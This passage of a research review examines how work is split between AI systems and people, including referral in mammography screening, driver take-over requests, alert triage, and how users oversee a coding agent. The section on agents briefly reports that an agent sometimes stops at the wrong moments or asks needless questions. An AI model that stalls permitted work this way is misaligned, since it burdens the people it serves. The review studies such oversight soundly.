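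One remedy is for people to check some of the cases the AI keeps. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on a demanding exam with images and found all of them overconfident, by up to 59.6 points. It proposes using confidence to sort outputs into groups instead of reading it as a probability. People then check a sample from each group and estimate the real error rate from the samples. A clinic can use this to estimate how many errors the AI makes with high confidence, but not to find the ones outside the samples.

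### Inputs unlike the training data

A clinic's new X-ray machine may produce images with a different contrast from any its AI has seen. The AI will still give a confidence for each one. Softmax divides all the probability among the listed answers and leaves none for "unlike anything in training". An odd image can easily land far from the boundary between "cancer" and "no cancer" and so receive a high score. The correction doesn't help, because the designers fitted it to images from the old machine.

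*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites earlier evidence that raw confidence becomes unreliable when questions come from a new domain. It also fits a correction on one set of trivia questions and applies it to another without refitting, but offers no guarantee for the result. Conformal methods are no better in principle, because their guarantee requires exchangeability, which means roughly that new cases could be shuffled in with the old ones without anyone noticing. A change of machine breaks that assumption immediately.

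Soen and colleagues note that simple score-based rules can fail under such shifts, and also when the available experts are specialised. Moghaddam and Alipour report that when one model hands cases on to another, plain confidence thresholds suffice only under restrictive conditions. Earlier work found that including some examples from outside the usual domain improves a correction, but this is only a partial remedy because designers have to know in advance what kinds of unusual cases to expect.

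### Human accuracy that varies from case to case

The cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment, the simulated person was right on 97.8 percent of horses but only 91.0 percent of cats. The published averages imply that the person was right on about 93 percent of the images handed over by learning to defer and about 91 percent of those handed over by the rival method, compared with 95 percent of all images. A person's accuracy on ordinary cases therefore overstates their accuracy on the doubtful ones.

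The five-case example is quite sensitive to the reader's accuracy on the referred cases. Suppose the reader is right on 85 percent of cases in general but only 65 percent of those the AI would refer. The two referred cases then carry 0.35 expected errors each, which raises the total from 0.46 to 0.86. Adding the cost of the reviews brings it to 0.96, which is worse than letting the AI decide everything. With the 65 percent figure, Chow's rule would refer only the last case. A plain threshold can't reveal the mistake because it doesn't use the reader's results.

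Learning to defer can inherit problems from the people and models it combines. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Their classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others, while the simulated person's rate was only 3 points higher. When a system decided which tweets to refer to the person by comparing confidence in the classifier with confidence in the person, the gap grew to 44.9 points, nearly double the classifier's own. Their own method did not do significantly better. Adding the fairer simulated person made the outcome less fair, so a clinic would need to measure the combined system's errors for each group of patients.

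A person's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who interpreted mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy scans that they correctly cleared, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. The opposite happened in the English screening trial, where readers recalled fewer healthy women as a session went on. The workshop result may not apply to routine screening, and neither pattern can serve as a general rule about tired readers.

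The standard loss cannot account for such changes because it draws the person's answer from a distribution that depends on the case, not on the hour or the number of earlier cases. Mou and colleagues have begun to replace it with rules that follow the person's recent results or workload, as have Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Such work is still the exception, and only 10 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review model uncertainty about the person at all.

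## Where is uncertainty-based allocation used, and has anyone measured attention there?

The most thorough tests of uncertainty-based allocation in real work come from breast cancer screening. Related schemes exist in cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, and in AI agents that write software or watch for cyber attacks. Researchers in all three areas have published a lot about accuracy, workload or reaction times, but much less about whether people stay attentive over hours of work.

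### Decision referral in mammography

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scheme called decision referral. An AI scores each woman's mammograms from 0 to 1 for how suspicious they look, and the scheme sets two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the AI classifies the exam as normal. Above the upper one, it confidently classifies the exam as suspicious, and a "safety net" warns any radiologist who has called that exam normal. Exams with scores in between go to the radiologist without any indication of the AI's assessment.

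The team tested the scheme on past exams from the German screening programme, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites whose images were not used to build the AI. They used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and a radiologist's original decision otherwise.

| Who decides | Cancers found (%) | Healthy women cleared (%) | Exams the AI clears alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
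| Radiologist alone | 87.2 | 93.4 | none |
| AI alone | 84.6 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8 | 94.3 | 63.0 |
| Decision referral, AI clears more and warns less | 86.8 | 95.9 | 73.8 |
| Decision referral, AI clears less and warns more | 93.3 | 91.0 | 44.5 |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but in the main setting the combination beat the radiologist on both. This is because the AI was better than the radiologists on the exams where it was confident, and its weak answers were mostly in the middle band that it handed over to them. The last two rows show that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. A clinic can save more work by letting the AI clear three quarters of the exams, but if the AI also warns less often, the clinic finds no more cancers than a radiologist would. With the same amount of clearing and the most frequent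 warnings tested, it finds 90.6 percent of cancers, but the share of healthy women cleared falls to 92.9 percent, slightly below the radiologist's.

These gains come from a simulation with generous assumptions. The data include only cancers that screening detected, so the percentages of cancers found leave out any that both readers missed. The simulated radiologist also accepts every confident answer from the AI. More important for attention, the simulation uses decisions that radiologists made while reading every exam, and assumes they would judge the referred exams just as well if they saw only those. Leibig and colleagues expected cancers to be about as rare among the referred exams as among all exams, so referral would not give the reader more frequent targets, which are generally easier to detect. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

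CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, sets the thresholds by estimating, for each level of the AI's score, whether the AI or the clinician is more often right. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it learns this from past cases, using the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It never uses the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough. The result usually looks like decision referral, with the AI deciding at very low and very high scores and the clinician in between. CoDoC is a form of post-hoc learning to defer, since the original AI stays unchanged.

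On a British mammography dataset, CoDoC cut false positives by 25 percent compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers. Letting the AI decide some cases alone reduced the number clinicians had to read by about two thirds. For tuberculosis X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI systems. But Dvijotham and Cemgil used only historical records, so no clinician worked with CoDoC during the research, and they could not measure its effect on clinicians' fatigue or attention.

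### Decision referral with working radiologists

Vara's system later went into routine use, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as usual. The AI labelled 56.7 percent of exams "normal" in the worklist and triggered the safety net for 1.5 percent.

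This scheme was weaker than the simulated one because radiologists still had to read the exams labelled normal. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI software, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recalls for further tests were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The radiologists could also choose, exam by exam, whether to read in the AI software or in their usual program, so PRAIM combined an adaptive rule with an adaptable choice. Some radiologists read the exams labelled normal one after another in the AI software, then switched programs for the rest. They did this partly for convenience, because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function at first and joint discussions of suspicious cases ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. The habit gave the AI group easier exams, so Eisemann and colleagues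 had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data. Their checks suggest that the correction worked, though a randomised trial would not have needed it.

PRAIM offers some indirect evidence about attention. The median reading time was 16 seconds for exams labelled normal, 30 seconds for unlabelled ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Readers may have spent less time on the exams labelled normal because those exams were easier, or because they looked less carefully after seeing the label. Reading times in the control group could have separated the two explanations, but the researchers had no technical means of recording them.

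Among exams that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found cancer less often in the AI group (20 cancers in 154,891 exams, or 1.3 per 10,000) than in the control group (25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000), as one would expect if the label made readers less careful. These cancers are the AI's confident errors, which only a watchful person can catch. However, readers in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women whose exams carried the label (1.2 percent against 1.1), which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking. The numbers of cancers are also small, and a radiologist who noticed something odd in the AI software could have finished the report in the other program, which could move the exam into the control group. The comparison is therefore a reason to investigate complacency, but only weak evidence that it occurred.

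The safety net, by contrast, drew the reader's attention back to an exam they had just dismissed. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up over the next two to three years can show how many of those women had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams labelled normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7 percent, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group. On these figures, the safety net would add far more detected cancers than would be missed by not reading the exams the AI wrongly labelled normal. But the calculation, like the earlier simulation, assumes that readers would perform the same on the remaining exams.

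### MASAI and triage by risk

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The AI gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the images with the highest scores.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports this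 as 12 percent fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but the uncertainty range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The evidence for better detection is firmer. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. The AI group also required 44.2 percent less reading work, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

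MASAI and decision referral select different exams, though people often discuss them together. MASAI uses risk, which is the chance that a woman has cancer. Decision referral uses uncertainty, which is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong and is highest when the evidence for and against cancer is evenly balanced. Risk and uncertainty are both low for exams that look clearly healthy, but exams that look clearly cancerous have high risk and low uncertainty. Three imaginary exams show the difference, assuming the second and third both get the highest risk score.

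| AI's estimated chance of cancer | AI's chance of error | Referral by uncertainty | Triage by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | AI clears the exam | One reader |
| 50% | 50% | A reader decides | Two readers |
| 97% | 3% | AI flags the exam | Two readers |

In MASAI, people read every exam, and the AI decides only how many people read each one. When the AI is confidently wrong, one reader can therefore still catch the error. That reader can see the low risk score, though, which might make them less likely to catch it. MASAI's good results support using AI in screening, but they can't show that people stay accurate when an AI reads most exams alone.

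Other studies divide the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists. This is static allocation, since the AI's share was the same for every exam. The AI and the remaining radiologist found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* reverses referral in some of its tests on past mammograms, giving the AI the final decision in uncertain cases. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a three-year trial in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women. It has no results yet.

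### What screening studies measured about attention

The main outcomes of PRAIM and MASAI are averages over all exams, which can easily hide a drop in a reader's accuracy late in a session. PRAIM's planned outcomes were cancer detection, recalls, the AI's predictions and reading time, none of which measures how a reader's performance changes during a session. A proper test would have to record each exam's place in the session, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did for readers without AI. They treated any gap of 20 minutes without a decision as a break and counted exams from there. A clinic could apply the same method to the time stamps of an AI-supported program at little extra cost.

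Field studies of vigilance are rare. Among 608 vigilance studies in a medical database, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four done in real working conditions, apart from their own. Two were of radar operators, one of airport baggage screeners, and one of Norwegian mammogram readers. In the baggage study, screeners who worked for 20 minutes detected the same share of test items as those who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose their own breaks. None of the four examined what happens when an AI chooses which cases a person sees.

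Eye tracking could show more directly whether readers search an image less thoroughly. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study, with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays, of how boxes drawn around suspicious areas affect a reader's search. Researchers could use the same method to compare how a reader searches in the first and third hours of reading referred cases.

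### Take-over requests in cars

A conditionally automated (level 3) car drives itself in certain situations, such as on a motorway in good weather, and lets the driver do something else. When it can no longer continue, it issues a take-over request, typically a sound and a dashboard message, and the driver has to resume control within seconds.

Researchers usually study take-overs in driving simulators. In a typical study, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers took over in nine scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three activities other than driving. The researchers recorded reaction times, drivers' ratings of their own take-overs, and objective measures of their driving, then related these to the drivers' situation awareness and spare mental capacity.

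Most take-over requests depend on the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer allows it to drive itself. The car might check its position, its speed and the weather against fixed limits. If the motorway ends in two kilometres, the car issues a request even if it is driving well. Feigh and colleagues would class this as a trigger based on place or environment. The driver may know about such a request long in advance and can plan around it.

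A request based on uncertainty comes instead from the car's estimate of its own reliability. For example, the software may calculate that an object on the road ahead is about equally likely to be a plastic bag or a piece of metal. The weather and road may be well within the permitted limits, so the driver has no reason to expect a request. The two kinds of request can overlap when the limits depend on perception. Faded lane markings may break a fixed rule that lanes must be visible, and also make the software unsure where the lane is.

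Uncertainty is harder to use as a trigger for handing control to a person in a car than in a clinic. A doubtful mammogram can wait until a radiologist is ready, but a car at motorway speed travels more than 30 metres every second, so the software's uncertainty has to rise early enough for the driver to look up, understand the situation and act. Like a screening AI, the software will not request human help if it is confident and wrong.

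A car can display its uncertainty continuously instead of waiting to ask the driver to take over. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath used a simulator to show some drivers a symbol whenever the automation was unsure. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a larger safety margin before a possible collision than drivers without the symbol. They also understood the situation better and trusted the automation more.

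*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which one group of 59 Swedish drivers saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope with snow. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, yet spent more time looking away from the road. This is useful if the display is reliable, because the drivers saved their attention for the moments that required it. But they also relied on the display to know when to look, so they would be worse placed to respond if it showed high confidence when the car could not cope.

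The design of the display also affects how well people monitor the road. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) tracked people's eyes as they watched videos in a simulated self-driving car. Some saw a bar that showed the car's uncertainty, some had their video interrupted when the car was unsure, and others had both or neither. After interruptions, people began to switch their gaze between the video and the road, especially if the bar had warned them first. The bar alone made their monitoring worse than no display. Interrupting the video seems to be a better way to bring people's attention back to the road than showing only a bar, at least for a while.

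Driving researchers have studied the effects of time more than screening researchers have. *DeepTake* (2020), a paper on predicting how drivers will respond to take-over requests, cites experiments on fatigue and the length of the automated drive. In such experiments, the researchers usually choose in advance when each driver gets a request. That is a sensible way to measure the effect of a long wait, but it cannot show how attention changes when the frequency of requests depends on the car's uncertainty. The three display experiments used uncertainty but were not designed to measure a decline in attention over hours.

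Some cars monitor the driver's state while automation is on. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, open eyes or deliberate head movements. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver and eventually signals the driver to take over. These checks can detect a sleeping driver but may miss one who is absorbed in a film, because that driver still blinks and moves.

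### AI agents that stop to ask

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, divides decisions with its user in three ways. One is a fixed rule that, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, requires the agent to get permission to run commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder it started in. Users can also change the division by approving whole classes of actions in advance or stopping the agent at any time, which makes the division adaptable. The agent also stops to ask a question when it is unsure how to proceed, which is a loose form of uncertainty-based allocation.

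Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in data from late 2025 and early 2026, an AI agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

The agent asks more questions as tasks get more complex, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But perhaps only half of the agent's stops resemble the referral of a doubtful case. In a sample of 500,000, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 percent to clarify a vague request. Another 21 percent were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 12 percent to request passwords or access, and 11 percent to get approval. An agent that lacks a password may be quite certain about what to do. Anthropic also notes that the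 agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. It did not measure how often the agent went ahead confidently and made a mistake, which is the figure that someone relying on its questions would most need.

Users' habits changed with experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions in advance | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
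| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn here lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Beginners mostly check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic interprets as a form of active monitoring. Across all experience levels, users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32 percent of interruptions), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent).

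The interpretation is plausible, but the data can't show how well users monitor the agent, because they include how often users interrupted it but not how often it went wrong. Without the number of errors, users' sensitivity and criterion, in the terms of signal detection theory, are both unknown. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and their agents may also make more mistakes that nobody notices. The comparison also covers months of experience, whereas vigilance concerns attention over the hours within a session.

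The median wait for a turn to finish was about 45 seconds. Ficarella and colleagues saw people disengage from a simulated autopilot after gaps in that range. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Few people would watch a screen for that long, and many presumably do something else. In later research on October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is long enough for attention to fade.

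Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that frequent permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is close to complacency, but it arises in people who are constantly responding, whereas Mackworth's observers mostly waited. It suggests that extra decisions do not keep someone attentive if nearly all of them have the same answer. Anthropic's remedies include a restricted environment in which dangerous actions are impossible, and auto mode, which reduces the number of prompts.

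People also seem to supervise difficult work less closely. Across other companies' uses of Anthropic's models, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks involved a person in some way, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, so users depend more on the agent's own questions in the tasks where errors are hardest to spot.

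### Oversight in cyber operations

Network security teams receive more alerts than they can examine. A 2023 industry survey found that they received an average of 4,484 a day, left 67 percent unaddressed and considered 83 percent false alarms. The usual solution is to send people the cases that the AI rates as riskiest or most uncertain. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, argue that this wrongly assumes that the reviewer's capacity is constant, so a tired reviewer gets the same referrals as a fresh one.

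Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat systems and also watches a security display for nearly a thousand connected devices. They propose estimating the technician's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, three or more manoeuvres in an hour, or travel at periscope depth would each count as high load. They would also estimate the risk of a cyber attack, which rises when the submarine is communicating with the outside world.

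For each alert, the system would then either handle and log it without help, show the technician only the riskiest step of the AI's reasoning, request a full review, or pass the alert to experts on shore when a connection exists. High workload would raise the threshold for showing unimportant alerts, and a high risk of attack would lower the threshold for all alerts. The trigger combines the machine's uncertainty with the technician's likely state, and needs no body sensors.

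Conklin and colleagues recognise that such a system could teach technicians to accept whatever it does, especially when they are busy. They therefore require a log of every hidden alert and occasional compulsory reviews of cases the AI would otherwise handle alone. Those reviews would keep people in practice and might catch some errors the AI makes with high confidence.

The proposal is untested and involved no participants. Conklin and colleagues present its central claim, that the submarine's surroundings predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis, and the thresholds are their initial guesses. The system also has no way to tell a rested technician from one whose mind has wandered. It counts a submarine travelling deep and undisturbed as low load, and so treats its technician as having plenty of capacity. If underload makes attention drift, that quiet watch could be the most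 dangerous one. The system would send more alerts for direct review at such times, which might help.

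## How well do people allocate work when the choice is theirs?

Adaptable allocation lets people choose how to divide the work, unlike the submarine proposal, in which the technician would have no say in which alerts reached the screen. The success of adaptable allocation therefore depends on how well people choose. Psychologists have let people set a machine's share of the work in simulated control rooms, and computer scientists have let them hand individual cases to an AI. Participants mostly liked having the choice but often chose badly.

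### What the user controls

Many adaptable systems offer levels of automation, from doing everything by hand to leaving everything to the machine. *What to Automate* (2013) distinguishes the level of automation from its type, which is the kind of mental work the machine supports, such as perceiving or deciding. An aircraft autopilot is adaptable because the pilot can change its level at any time.

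Other systems let people delegate whole tasks. A plant operator might leave one tank to the machine and run another by hand. Users of Claude Code do something similar when they approve a class of actions in advance.

People have the most fine-grained choice when they decide case by case. In the screening clinic, a reader could look at each scan and either judge it or pass it to the AI. This reverses uncertainty-based referral, because the person has to recognise which scans they would probably get wrong and pass those to the AI.

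### The case for letting people choose

Static automation can leave people feeling that the work is no longer theirs, and their skills can fade. Aviation Today's *how increasing levels of automation impact air traffic controllers* (2022) presents adaptable automation as a remedy for both. It quotes the researcher Michèle Rieth, who thinks people are more likely to lose their sense of autonomy and competence when a machine makes decisions than when it only supplies information.

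Another argument for letting people choose is predictability. A controller who turns the automation on has picked the moment and expects it to act, whereas a system that switches by its own rule can interrupt at a bad time. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* reports an air traffic experiment in which more system-triggered support made participants more frustrated and less willing to accept it, and did not improve their workload ratings. The paper suggests that machines should help controllers combine information but leave every decision to them.

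The argument most relevant to attention is that people who keep some of the work, and choose which part, will follow it closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, reviewed earlier research and found many studies in which people had better situation awareness with adaptable than with full automation. But few studies had compared adaptable automation with a fixed intermediate level, which also keeps people involved.

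There is fairly good evidence that people feel more autonomous when they can choose how automation helps them. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design*, ran the same online experiment with 93 novices and then with 126 air traffic controllers. Everyone did two tasks at once. Some had automation that supplied information, some had automation that made decisions, and the rest could switch between the two types. In both samples, the people who could switch felt more autonomous, were highly satisfied and saw their own role more positively. They performed no worse, and their workload was no higher. But an online experiment can hardly show whether skills fade, since that takes months or years.

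### How often people switch

People who can change the level of automation seldom do. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017), by Sauer and Chavaillaz, pools five experiments in which 154 people operated a simulated complex work environment with up to six levels of automation. About 95 percent of them used one level for more than half of the time. Participants strongly preferred levels in the middle of the scale to those near either end. Most switched rarely, and usually to a nearby level.

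An operator who picks a level early and then leaves it alone has a nearly static allocation, though one set to their own taste. This weakens the hope that people using adaptable systems will take work back when they are bored and hand it over when they are tired. It doesn't undermine the argument from autonomy, because the people in Rieth and colleagues' experiments also switched rarely and still felt more autonomous, so having the option seems to matter more to them than using it.

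### Chosen and assigned levels

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, examined whether people detect signals better at a level they choose or at one that someone assigns to them. Students watched lines flash on a screen and listened to tones in earphones, and had to pick out the short ones. A target line lasted 125 milliseconds and any other line 250. Target tones lasted 200 milliseconds and the others 250. A machine judged the same signals and was right 90 percent of the time. It could help in four ways:

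- Level 1: the person judges every signal without help.
- Level 2: the person answers, sees the machine's answer, and can then change their own.
- Level 3: signals on the left follow level 2 and signals on the right follow level 4.
- Level 4: the machine answers, and the person has three seconds to overrule it.

In one experiment, 36 students chose among these levels and could change as often as they liked. In another, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 students from the same pool at random to level 2 or level 4 for the whole task. The table gives the average sensitivity (d′) in each experiment.

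| | Lines | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| Students chose the level | 1.14 | 2.16 |
| Researchers assigned the level | 1.37 | 2.84 |

The students with an assigned level did better on both kinds of signal. Thropp and colleagues offer several possible reasons: watching the menu and switching levels takes attention, people may not notice that they need more help, and they may like a way of working that doesn't suit them. The researchers warn engineers that people may want a different amount of control than they need.

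The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table because the two groups of students were in separate experiments. The averages for students who chose also seem to include answers they gave before seeing the machine's, while the averages for assigned students include only final answers. When students who chose had to judge lines and tones together, seeing the machine's answers raised their d′ for lines from 1.04 to 1.25. That increase is about as large as the whole gap between the groups for lines, but the gap for tones is probably too large for the early answers to explain.

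People seem to ask for more help when they find the work hard. Students used level 4 for 41 percent of the time when they judged both lines and tones, and for 30 percent when they judged only one. All the students had scored either high or low on a questionnaire about how well they control their attention. In the visual tasks, the low scorers spent 57 percent of their time at level 4 and only 8 percent at level 1.

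People are less good at judging when the machine is more likely to be right. A machine that is right on 90 percent of targets and 90 percent of other signals has a d′ of about 2.6. Students assigned to level 4 averaged 2.27 across lines and tones, so they would have scored higher if they had never overruled the machine. Those assigned to level 2, who had to answer first, averaged 1.77.

### A simulated chemical plant

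Le Blanc and colleagues compared adaptable automation with the fixed middle level that earlier studies had mostly left out. Sixteen employees of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a simulated chemical plant and had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. After a day of training, each person completed four sessions. Every session included one 20-minute run in each of four modes.

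In manual mode, the person operated every pump and valve. In intermediate mode, the machine warned of coming problems and proposed a remedy, which the person could accept or ignore. In adaptable mode, the person could hand any of four groups of tasks to the machine, as long as the earlier steps were also automatic. In automatic mode, the machine ran everything and the person watched for failures.

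During each run, customers changed their orders twice and equipment failed twice. In some failures a pump slowly lost flow with no explicit warning. The table shows the average number of seconds the plant spent outside its limits in the minute after production resumed and in the minute after a fault.

| Mode | After a changed order (seconds) | After a fault (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
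| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

As the machine did more of the work, the plant ran better in normal conditions, but people coped worse when equipment failed. Le Blanc and colleagues had expected adaptable mode to beat intermediate mode after both changed orders and faults. It did better after changed orders but clearly worse after faults, probably because participants handed over most of the tasks when they could, which left them in nearly the same position as in automatic mode.

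Some of the delay after faults had nothing to do with attention, because people who had delegated a pump had to take it back before adjusting it, while those already running it by hand only had to adjust it. Measured awareness barely differed between modes. When the simulation froze and participants had to recall recent events, they averaged 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 or 5.74 in the others. The ranking of the two middle modes could also be partly chance, since there were only 16 participants and they differed widely. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 101 students, found no difference between those modes, though the students were beginners with only an hour's practice.

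Participants liked the adaptable mode best. They rated it the most stable and least complex of the four modes, and said it left them the most spare mental capacity. Yet they handled faults worse in it than in the intermediate mode. How in control people feel is therefore a poor guide to how ready they are for a fault.

### Who delegates better, people or the AI?

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiments most relevant to comparing allocation by model uncertainty with allocation by users. The two main studies had 902 participants, recruited online, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, they chose among ten answers, each illustrated with 13 example images, and earned five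 cents if they were correct. The AI was an image classifier from 2016 that classified 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

The first study had 449 participants. Some worked alone. Others knew how accurate the AI was and could press a button to pass a photograph to it, in which case its answer counted as theirs. In a third arrangement, the AI kept a photograph if its score for its best answer was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it to a person. This is Chow's rule with no penalty for review and one human error rate for all cases.

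| Who did the work | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7 |
| People, who could delegate to the AI | 74.0 |
| AI alone | 77.0 |
| AI, which could delegate to people | 87.0 |

People who could delegate to the AI were only slightly more accurate than people who couldn't, and the difference may be due to chance. They were also less accurate than the AI alone. But when the AI delegated to people, the pairs were much more accurate than either the AI or the people working alone. This gain hardly depended on the person's skill, since only three of the 146 pairs were less accurate than the AI alone.

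People delegating to the AI and the AI delegating to people had similar room to improve accuracy. Fügener and colleagues calculate that accuracy would have been 89.9 percent if every photograph that a person or the AI could get right had gone to one that would. This implies that people were right on about 56 percent of the photographs the AI got wrong, and the AI was right on about 64 percent of those people got wrong. A person with perfect knowledge of their own mistakes could therefore have gained about 18 percentage points by delegating, but people gained only about two. The AI could have gained about 13 points and gained 10.

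Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87 percent after the experiment, from the answers of people who had classified all 100 photographs and did not know that any AI would delegate to them. The result shows that the AI picked the right photographs to hand over, but it assumes that people would answer the same way if they received only those. Leibig and colleagues made the same assumption when they simulated decision referral in mammography.

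### Why people delegated the wrong photographs

Fügener and colleagues consider three reasons people might delegate poorly. People may not know a good rule, may not want to use the AI, or may lack "metaknowledge", the ability to tell what they know from what they don't. The second study tested these explanations with 453 participants, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated freely, as before. Another received advice to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For the last group, the system delegated those photographs automatically.

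| Condition | Photographs delegated (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1 | 74.8 |
| Advice to follow the rule | 34.2 | 76.7 |
| Automatic use of the rule | 33.5 | 77.5 |

In the last condition, people's own uncertainty determined which photographs went to the AI. Their accuracy rose by less than three points, to about the level of the AI alone, even though they handed over a third of the photographs. Not knowing a good rule therefore explains only a small part of the problem.

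The photographs people delegated suggest that their metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know, was limited. Among photographs that at least 70 percent of people could classify correctly, delegation followed difficulty quite closely, and people kept the easiest ones. Among the 41 harder photographs, neither delegation nor, on average, people's stated certainty was detectably related to difficulty. Someone might keep a photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed because they felt sure of a wrong answer, and delegate another that they would have classified correctly.

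People's certainty did predict their accuracy to some extent. In the free-choice group, participants were right on 43 percent of the photographs they kept when their certainty was 1, and on 52, 68 and 87 percent when it was 2, 3 and 4. But even at the top rating, they were wrong on about one in eight.

Poor self-knowledge looks like a larger problem than reluctance to delegate, because accuracy barely rose when delegation more than doubled. Fügener and colleagues reject reluctance as an explanation, since people delegated the photographs they felt unsure about and delegated far more once they had advice. But reluctance may have played some part. With a free choice, half of the participants delegated eight photographs or fewer, although people working alone got about 28 wrong. When low ratings triggered automatic delegation, people also gave higher ratings regardless of how hard the photographs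 were, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have done this to avoid delegating.

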